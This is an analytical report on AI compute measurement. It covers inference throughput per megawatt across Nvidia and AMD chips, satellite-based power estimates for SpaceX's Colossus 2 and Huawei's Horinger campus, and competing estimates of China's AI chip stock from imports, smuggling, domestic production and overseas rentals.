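| Number format | GB300 at 4 bits to GB300 at 8 bits | about 1.5 |
| Links between chips | GB200 rack to B200 servers at 60 tokens per second per user | almost 3 |
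| Multi-token prediction | Cost per token without it to cost with it | 4.4 |

An analyst can't multiply these ratios together, because each depends on the speed per user. Patel and colleagues found that the rack lost nearly all its advantage over the B200 at 130 tokens per second per user. Batches are small at that speed and a single server can handle the work, so the rack's extra links hardly help. By contrast, multi-token prediction, like other forms of speculative decoding, helps less when batches are large.

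### What H100-equivalents leave out

These results make H100-equivalents a poor measure of serving capacity. An H200 counts as one H100. A B300 counts as about two and a half, because Patel and colleagues give the B300's generation the same rated 8-bit speed as the GB200.

A stock of 1,000 H100-equivalents could be 1,000 H100s, 1,000 H200s or 400 B300s. At the rates SemiAnalysis measured for R1 at 50 tokens per second per user, these stocks would process about 74,000, 982,000 and 712,000 tokens per second, respectively. Counting in H100-equivalents treats them as equal, although the H200s process 13 times as many tokens as the H100s. It also overstates the B300 relative to the H200, because the B300's lead in this test is smaller than its lead in arithmetic.

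The error is smaller for models that fit easily in memory. On gpt-oss-120b, the B200's threefold advantage over the H100 per megawatt implies a roughly fourfold advantage per chip, while its advantage in arithmetic is a little over twofold. For very large models, the conversion can become meaningless. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, more than eight H200s can hold. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, struggled to serve it at all. An operator with many H100s may therefore have plenty of arithmetic capacity but be unable to serve such a model at a useful speed.

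An inventory by chip type avoids most of this error. An analyst with only a total could weight chips by memory bandwidth for long answers and by arithmetic speed for long inputs, but would still miss the effects of memory size and links.

### Better software on the same chips

Better software can raise output per megawatt on the same hardware. Shan and colleagues tracked the performance of DeepSeek V4 Pro on several chips for 43 days after its release in April 2026. On B200s running the serving program vLLM, output per megawatt at 50 tokens per second per user rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second. They used a constant 2.17 kilowatts of facility power per chip in the calculation, so the whole 1.7-fold gain came from software.

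SGLang's performance on the B300 tripled in less than a week. Its developers combined the work of many of the model's experts into one program, which removed pauses between calculations, and divided the experts among four chips instead of eight. On the GB300, engineers increased throughput partly by assigning more chips to prefill and spreading decode over 16 chips instead of 8, so each decode chip had to read fewer weights.

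AMD's MI355X improved by far the most, from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. It was barely usable at first. The chip could run only an 8-bit version of the model, many calculations used slow general-purpose code, and each user received 2.4 tokens per second. AMD's engineers then wrote faster programs for the chip and got 4-bit weights working. Even at 2,256 tokens per second per chip, each user received only 9.4 tokens per second, which is too slow for most commercial services. The gain was about a hundredfold because the first version was so poor, and software that already works well should not be expected to improve as much.

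Gains on established chips are much smaller. Patel and colleagues found that the H200's performance on R1 with Nvidia's own serving program did not change in the four months from October 2025, because it was already close to the theoretical limit. The newer B200 doubled its throughput at some speeds over the same period with SGLang. Specifications can be a poor guide to performance while software is immature. The B300's generation is specified to be 1.5 times as fast as the B200's at 4 bits and no faster at 8 bits, but in their tests it was up to 1.5 times as fast at 8 bits and only 1.1 times as fast at 4.

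Rankings can also change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X matched the B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, and the order changed within a week. A benchmark's date therefore matters as well as the chip's name. For a new chip or model, results from the first few weeks may be too low by a factor of two or three.

A sudden improvement also needs an accuracy check. For more than a week, Nvidia's serving program ran V4 Pro without crashing but corrupted the model's internal values and produced invalid text. A test that only counted tokens would have counted this text too.

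### The range for one megawatt

Estimating how much R1 output a site rated at one megawatt could produce starts with the number of chips it can power. If H100s and H200s need facility power in the same proportion to their ratings as the B200, each takes about 1.5 kilowatts, and the site can power about 660. The actual power per chip is probably somewhat higher, because the rest of a server doesn't use proportionally less power when its chips do. Using the B200's 2.17 kilowatts for the B300 gives about 460 chips, which may be too many.

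| Chip | Chips per rated megawatt | Input and output tokens per second, 50 per user | Output tokens per second, 50 per user | Input and output tokens per second at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 660 | 49,000 | 5,400 | 900,000 |
| H200 | 660 | 650,000 | 72,000 | 2,000,000 |
| B300 | 460 | 820,000 | 91,000 | 7,300,000 |

If the observer knows the speed per user but not the chip, output could be anywhere from 5,400 to 91,000 tokens per second, a factor of 17. Ruling out the H100 would narrow the range to between 72,000 and 91,000, because the B300's higher throughput per chip partly makes up for its higher power use.

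An observer who knows neither the chip nor the speed per user can only place total throughput between 49,000 and 7.3 million tokens per second, a factor of about 150. Identifying the chip narrows this to a factor of about three for the H200 and nine for the B300. The remaining range for the H100 is wider than the one in the table, because 660 chips running at the rate DeepSeek's H800s achieved would process about 1.8 million tokens per second, twice the table's highest H100 figure and 37 times its lowest.

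Counting agents gives a similarly wide range. If a GB300 needs as much power as a B200, Nvidia's per-chip figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that one rated megawatt supports about 900 agents on H200s or 26,000 on GB300 racks. A monitor who needs an upper bound and doesn't know which chips a site has must assume GB300 racks. Learning that the site has H200s would lower the estimate by a factor of nearly 30, though the monitor would have to allow for the better tuning that Artificial Analysis thinks possible.

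## Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger campus seen from outside

Calculating tokens per megawatt requires knowing a data centre's power. Epoch AI estimates this for large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, then works out how many chips the power could supply. At the end of November 2026, its public database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. They include Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose owner SpaceX has published chip numbers, and Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch AI had to infer the chips.

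### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find AI data centres. They usually learn of a site from the news or a company announcement, which sometimes gives only a rough location. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. From above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby.

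The researchers next need images sharp enough to count the cooling units and the fans on each one, which means a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity to remove heat indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI used specifications for hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. IT power then follows from

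IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Dividing by the cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others.

The images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons per minute, so the permitted flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 per cent of the model's figure.

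The last step converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in each server, and IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI assumes the building contains the types its owner acquired about three months before the building opened.

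When the owner has disclosed the number and type of chips, Epoch AI instead calculates the power from those figures. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes this method as more reliable, but the necessary information is harder to obtain.

### Colossus 2

Most of the figures for Colossus 2 come from the owner. SpaceX described the site's chips and power in its S-1 filing, the document that a company submits to American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) matches each group of chips in the filing to a stage of construction in the images:

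| Stage | Chips in total | Server power | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The first 110,000 chips are GB200s and the rest are GB300s. SpaceX's filing gives 830 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the AI servers alone. Epoch AI multiplies this by an assumed overhead of 1.14 to get IT power, so the well-known figure of 946 megawatts comes from the filing and not from counting fans.

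The images date each stage and show whether the owner's figures are physically plausible. In September 2025, the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. By June 2026, the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900, or 90 and 95 per cent of Epoch AI's figure. If SpaceX's "compute power" already included all the computing equipment, the true figure would be 830 megawatts, close to the cooling estimate. The images aren't precise enough to show whether it did.

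Permits provide another check, because the site first ran on gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the company has an air permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts. At 1.2 to 1.4 watts of facility power per watt of IT power, the turbines could support 860 to 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment. That range includes 946 megawatts, but the permit is a poor guide to what was running in June. The permitted turbines will probably make up a permanent power plant, and the company has agreed to remove 69 turbines from the site over the coming year.

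In late 2026, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional electricity supplier, connected the site to the grid, so turbines no longer limited its power. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the connection would add almost a gigawatt. The supplier did not confirm the amount or say how much was available immediately.

Musk has claimed more for the site than the physical evidence supports. In January 2026, he said that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, a figure associated with 550,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI had found only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts. SpaceX's filing supports Epoch AI's finding. It lists only 110,000 chips in the first group, and the images show that the cooling for the second group was still incomplete in January. Epoch AI's forecast was a little optimistic too. It expected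 the site to reach a gigawatt by May, but its estimate for mid-June was still 946 megawatts.

Epoch AI's website still showed that estimate on 27 November. By 30 November, Epoch AI had raised it to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 580,000 chips if all are of the same generation. According to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), Musk expects twice as many chips by the end of the year, about 1.2 million, with 770,000 in three buildings and about 420,000 at two new sites in Southaven.

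At the power per chip in Epoch AI's June estimate, 1.2 million chips would need about 2.6 gigawatts of IT power. The permitted turbines and the new grid connection together would provide about 2.2 gigawatts, and some of that has to run the cooling. Musk may be right about how many chips the buildings will hold by then, but the chips could not all run at full power on those two supplies. Musk earlier claimed more than a gigawatt of computing equipment around Memphis, and Skidmore similarly points out that it is unclear how much of it was running and how much still lacked electricity.

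### Horinger: 30 per cent of the power, 7 per cent of the computing

Huawei has published much less about its campus, so estimates of its capacity rely more on images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space, which requires more cooling, so Cottier and Bye conclude that the northern buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling, and the cooling model estimates a total of 286 megawatts of IT power for these.

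Horinger's 286 megawatts is 30 per cent of Colossus 2's 946 megawatts. Yet Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has only 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the computing power at Colossus 2. The two ratios differ by a factor of four, partly because 286 megawatts is the power the four buildings could support when full rather than the power in use.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies each building's capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. This reduces the total for the four buildings to about 216 megawatts. One building had shown no sign of operation by November, and the other three account for 170 megawatts.

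| What the comparison includes | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buildings with full racks | 286 MW | 946 MW | 30% |
| Four buildings with 76% of racks in use | 216 MW | 946 MW | 23% |
| The three running buildings only | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Computing, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |

Unused capacity thus explains a factor of 1.7, and the chips explain the remaining factor of 2.5. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents for each megawatt in use, and Colossus 2 has about 1,180. Huawei's main chip at Horinger, the Ascend 910C, has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. SpaceX's Blackwell chips each count as 2.5 H100s, but the 910C needs about 70 per cent as much power as one of them. The estimates therefore imply that Nvidia's chips are two and a half times as efficient as Huawei's. Dividing Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents by 286 megawatts would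 make the difference look fourfold, because that figure includes unused capacity.

The figures in the table were current in Epoch AI's database in early November 2026, though the latest stage for Colossus 2 dates from June and Horinger's from August. With the late-November figure for Colossus 2, Horinger's share of the computing falls to 5.5 per cent. If Horinger's fourth building opened in December, as Epoch AI expects, the campus would have 104,000 H100-equivalents and its share would return to 7 per cent. A sixth building, due in early 2028, would raise the total to 141,000. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1.8 million in early 2027.

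Epoch AI uses small details to judge whether a building is running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above the cooling towers. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which means they were turning, and cars were parked outside one building. For the fourth building, Epoch AI relied on a local government's September notice that construction was complete, and added three months for installing the servers.

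The 286-megawatt figure is an upper limit on the power in use only if the cooling model is right. The true capacity could be higher, although the other evidence suggests it is lower. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared the figure with the capacities of the campus substation (304 megawatts) and its backup generators (230 megawatts). If the substation also powers the cooling, about 220 to 250 megawatts would remain for computing equipment. The generators are weaker evidence, because operators of large AI sites increasingly install less backup power than the site's peak demand.

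The number of chips is less certain than the power. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months from sale to use, and arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. The occupancy figure of 76 per cent is for the whole district, and the AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. The three running buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents if their racks were full. Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger could have from 3 to 13 per cent of the computing power at Colossus 2, even if the Colossus 2 figure is exact.

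### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity can be as much as double or as little as half what its model predicts, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. The model's actual errors have been much smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, including Omaha, the estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI adjusted it after seeing larger errors on the same data.

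Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's total IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For Horinger's four buildings, that means between about 200 and 400 megawatts. The range for Colossus 2 should be narrower because its estimate starts from disclosed chips.

Using several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, some from reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

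Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error than these ranges allow for. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the error because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power, but they might have missed an overestimate of 50 per cent.

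Agreement between organisations is reassuring only if they worked independently. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) lists about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site in Memphis. Those chips add up to 276,000 H100-equivalents, exactly the number in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), so both probably used the same company statements. Their power figures differ more, at about 300 and 340 megawatts respectively.

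Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies instead of publishing it, and Epoch AI has published its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

Companies have occasionally confirmed what trackers found. Cleanview, which sells data on data centres, identified Amazon as the developer of a planned 7.65-gigawatt gas power plant in West Texas, and says Amazon confirmed its report within days. The confirmation was a check on the owner and the plan, but it didn't test whether anyone can estimate a site's computing capacity.

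Cleanview also checked the developer Fermi America's claim, on its website, that the first stage of construction at its Project Matador site was complete. Satellite images showed that none of the data-centre buildings had begun to rise. As with Musk's gigawatt claim in January, the images were enough to refute the claim without a precise measurement. Someone monitoring a site can be much more confident that it lacks the cooling for a gigawatt than that it has 350 megawatts rather than 300.

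### What the images leave out

Images don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI knows that Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1 because Anthropic and SpaceX signed an agreement in May 2026. It lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business as users of Colossus 2, but doesn't say how much each uses. ServerNews reports that SpaceX has also made large rental agreements with Google and the AI company Reflection.

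Images alone can hardly show whether chips are training models or running them for users, because both kinds of work need similar chips and cooling. Musk has said that one of the new Southaven sites will train models and the other will run them. The purpose of the Horinger campus is also partly a guess. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, but the campus probably has many kinds of customers.

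A turning fan shows that a building is running but is a poor guide to how busy the chips are. Epoch AI says that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. For Colossus 2 in June, that would be roughly 570 to 760 megawatts of IT power. Even a meter reading would not show which model was running or how many tokens it produced.

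These gaps matter more for serving capacity than the errors in measuring power. The 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in June would fill about 6,100 racks of 72. SemiAnalysis' measurements and Epoch AI's estimate give a range of 100,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second per rack for Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token inputs. If every chip served that model, the site would produce 0.6 to 2.4 billion output tokens per second, a fourfold range even with the number of chips and the model known. Actual output could be far lower, since much of the site may be training models.

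### How much of the world's computing the database covers

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. It compares the capacity of the sites it has found with the total implied by its chip sales estimates, so errors in either number affect the result.

Press accounts have confused the share of AI computing Epoch AI has found with the share it has missed. In *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, Jacobs wrote that facilities hidden from Epoch AI made up roughly 15 per cent of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. If that were right, the database would have covered 85 per cent at the time, which is above the top of the interval Epoch AI gives now, after adding more sites. The 15 per cent must be the share Epoch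 AI had found, and coverage has roughly tripled in a year.

The missing half reflects how Epoch AI selects and measures sites. It mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, though its criteria are looser outside the United States. Most of the sites it includes are American. Some designs are also hard to measure. Its cooling model, for example, does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, each of which can hold tens of thousands of chips.

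Adding up the known sites in a country therefore gives a lower bound on its computing capacity, and in China that bound could be very low. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They estimate that Horinger used only 11 per cent of the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold early enough to be running by August 2026.

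## Counting the AI chips in China

Known data centres account for only a small part of China's AI chips, so analysts estimate the total from sales, production and smuggling cases instead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, made the most detailed attempt in April 2026. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, added up four sources of chips:

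| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total comes from adding the four lower ends together and the four upper ends together. That is too wide for a 90 per cent interval unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

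The first three sources add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. That is about 9 per cent of the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar share, about 10 per cent since 2022, from customs records and estimates of Chinese production. The two figures aren't fully independent, because Zakaria took many of his numbers from Epoch AI.

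A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit operations.

### From revenue to chip counts

Legal imports are the best-documented part, although Nvidia rarely says how many chips of each type it sells. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing, estimates how much came from each type of chip, and divides by an average price:

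number of chips = revenue × share from that chip / average price

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, for China after the US tightened its export rules in October 2023. Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and about 13 per cent of it, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth in the following quarter, before the US stopped the sales. At Epoch AI's average prices of about $12,200 in 2024 and $11,400 in 2025, these sales amount to 1.49 million chips.

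ChinaTalk lists 1,495,352 chips, a far more precise figure than the price data support. Press reports give prices from $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, so the same revenue could correspond to between 1.2 and 1.8 million chips.

Epoch AI could check its method against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for sales outside China up to October 2025. Huang gave 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells, but the Blackwell figure counted dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, so 6 million dies equals 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15 per cent too low.

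The estimates are less reliable for companies that don't report revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI first estimated, partly from satellite images of data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. Epoch AI has no model of its own for Huawei and combines other analysts' estimates.

ChinaTalk's total doesn't allow for chips that have failed or been retired. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so the oldest imports, about 319,000 A100s and A800s, may already be going out of use. Removing all of them would cut the stock in China by only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 per cent. Failures among newer chips could reduce the stock more, particularly among smuggled chips, since Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of them.

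### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a 90 per cent range from 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold, using figures from investigative reporting.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses this approach for one half of its estimate. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI then scales up its result because some buyers probably don't use dealers. Journalists have spoken to only a few dozen sellers, and the volume per seller is uncertain by a factor of nearly 60, which helps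 explain why the CNAS range is so wide.

The other half of Epoch AI's estimate starts from indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, involving servers from Supermicro and chips bought by the cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths. Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI reduces the total for this and then scales it up for cases that nobody has discovered. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has come to light, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. (A note to the same report gives 10 to 60 per cent.)

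The assumed detection rate of a quarter is based partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are roughly 25 and 33 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. It affects the estimate more than any single case does, because lowering it from 80 to 10 per cent would multiply the estimate by eight.

The estimate based on cases has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, and the estimate based on dealers has a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combines them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than that of either estimate, which would be justified if their errors were independent. But the two estimates share some cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

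| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes fewer. Epoch AI also converted the CNAS figure to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk instead counts the same 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, because it assumes smugglers mostly chose the best chips available.

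New evidence can change these estimates a lot. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. For 2026, Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a figure of 276,000 chips from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank. That figure is based on the assumption that 4 per cent of planned American chip production will reach China illegally, so it doesn't confirm the other estimates.

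### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, it has overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source, at least in rated arithmetic speed. Yet estimates of its output in 2025 differ by a factor of four in chips and possibly eight in computing power. The last column uses the conversion rates implied by ChinaTalk's figures, about 0.34 H100s for the Ascend 910B and 0.77 for the newer 910C, except in Epoch AI's own row:

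| Source, for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | 230,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 67,000 to 154,000 |

Epoch AI follows the SemiAnalysis estimate closely because it is the most detailed, so the agreement between the top two rows isn't independent confirmation. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, a broker, differ mainly on the mix of chips. Their totals are only 15 per cent apart, but the mix matters because a 910C counts for more than twice as much as a 910B.

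The American figure probably measures something narrower. Epoch AI suggests it may cover only chips made entirely in China. Until the US tightened its controls, Huawei relied on dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on imported high-bandwidth memory. Both figures could be roughly right, because an estimate of shipments would include chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled parts, while an estimate of what Chinese factories can make would leave them out.

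Another possible cause is that one estimate counts dies and the other counts chips, a problem that also complicated Nvidia's figures. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* traces a figure of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs to the assumption that Huawei's partner SMIC had made 200,000 compute dies the year before and that its capacity hadn't grown. A 910C contains two dies, so 200,000 dies would be enough for only 100,000 of them. SemiAnalysis' 805,000 chips would need about 1.46 million dies, so if the American figure counts dies, the gap between the two estimates is sevenfold rather than fourfold.

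Estimates based on factory capacity also depend on yield, the share of dies that work. If the yield is twice what an analyst assumed, output will be twice the estimate. Press reports gave most of the rival estimates without their calculations, so outsiders can't check what yield they assume. The supply of memory can limit output more than the supply of dies, because Huawei can't use a finished die in an AI server without high-bandwidth memory to package with it.

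The cause of the gap matters for forecasts. If Huawei has been drawing on a stockpile, its output should fall when the stockpile runs out. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, predicted such a setback in a letter to the commerce secretary in December 2025. He said that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip procured illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and he expected its next chip to be worse (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

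Epoch AI's data showed no fall in Huawei's chip sales by March 2026. Cottier and Bye cite 907,000 Ascend 910Cs sold by then, compared with about 650,000 by the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's earlier estimate. If both figures are right, Huawei sold about 257,000 in the first quarter of 2026, about 70 per cent more than its quarterly average in 2025.

China's other chip designers add less to the total. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.2 million chips from nine of them, equivalent to only about 204,000 H100s. Cambricon, one of the nine, is unusual in publishing how many chips it sells. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 135,000 AI chips for data centres over 2024 and 2025, while ChinaTalk's figure is 170,000. The difference is equivalent to only 9,000 H100s, far less than the uncertainty about Huawei.

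### The H200s that mostly did not arrive

Licensed sales could have changed the total more than any of these disputes. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to Chinese companies, with a quarter of the price going to the US government. Nvidia initially planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock by mid-February 2026, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), a Reuters report.

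Chinese companies requested 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to figures that a House committee released in November 2026. Of the approved chips, 150,000 were for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

Few H200s seem to have reached China. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy them but Nvidia had delivered none. A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that Nvidia's November forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre chips there.

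If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had reached their buyers, China's legal imports would have nearly tripled, from 460,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.3 million. Counting approvals as deliveries would therefore have overstated the legal stock by more than its actual size.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, particularly in Malaysia. These chips were the largest part of ChinaTalk's total in April, and they are the hardest to estimate because cloud companies rarely name their customers. Zakaria started from clusters with known or likely Chinese users and multiplied the result to allow for clusters that nobody has found.

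ChinaTalk has since published very different figures. *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, from 17 November 2026, says rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing. A week later, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the share at roughly a fifth.

The estimate of rented chips has hardly changed, from 1.0 million H100-equivalents in April to about 1.2 million in the later article. If that is a fifth of the total, China has access to about 6 million, more than twice April's figure, and the part it doesn't rent has grown from 1.8 million to nearly 5 million in seven months. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, which would add only about 460,000 H100-equivalents over the whole year, so most of the increase probably comes from the new model and not from new chips.

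The evidence is better for some individual sites. According to ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch AI's data, sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants.

Rented capacity can also disappear quickly, unlike chips inside China, which stay there regardless of US policy. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, and the US rule on remote access that followed could end other contracts. A count of rented chips is therefore valid only for the date it describes.

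### Chips bought and chips running

Some of the chips in these totals have never been used. Cambricon made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, so about 8 per cent of its output stayed in stock. Cottier and Bye assume a four-month lag between a chip's sale and its use. On that assumption, if Huawei did sell 257,000 Ascend 910Cs in the first quarter of 2026, at least 28 per cent of all the 910Cs it had sold by the end of March were not yet running.

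Smuggled chips may take longer to enter use, since they pass through more intermediaries. Resale also makes them harder to count, because the same chips can appear in both an export case and a report on Chinese dealers. Electricity shortages are probably a smaller problem in China than in the United States. Cottier and Bye describe China's energy as abundant, although Huawei's Horinger campus seemed to have room for more servers.

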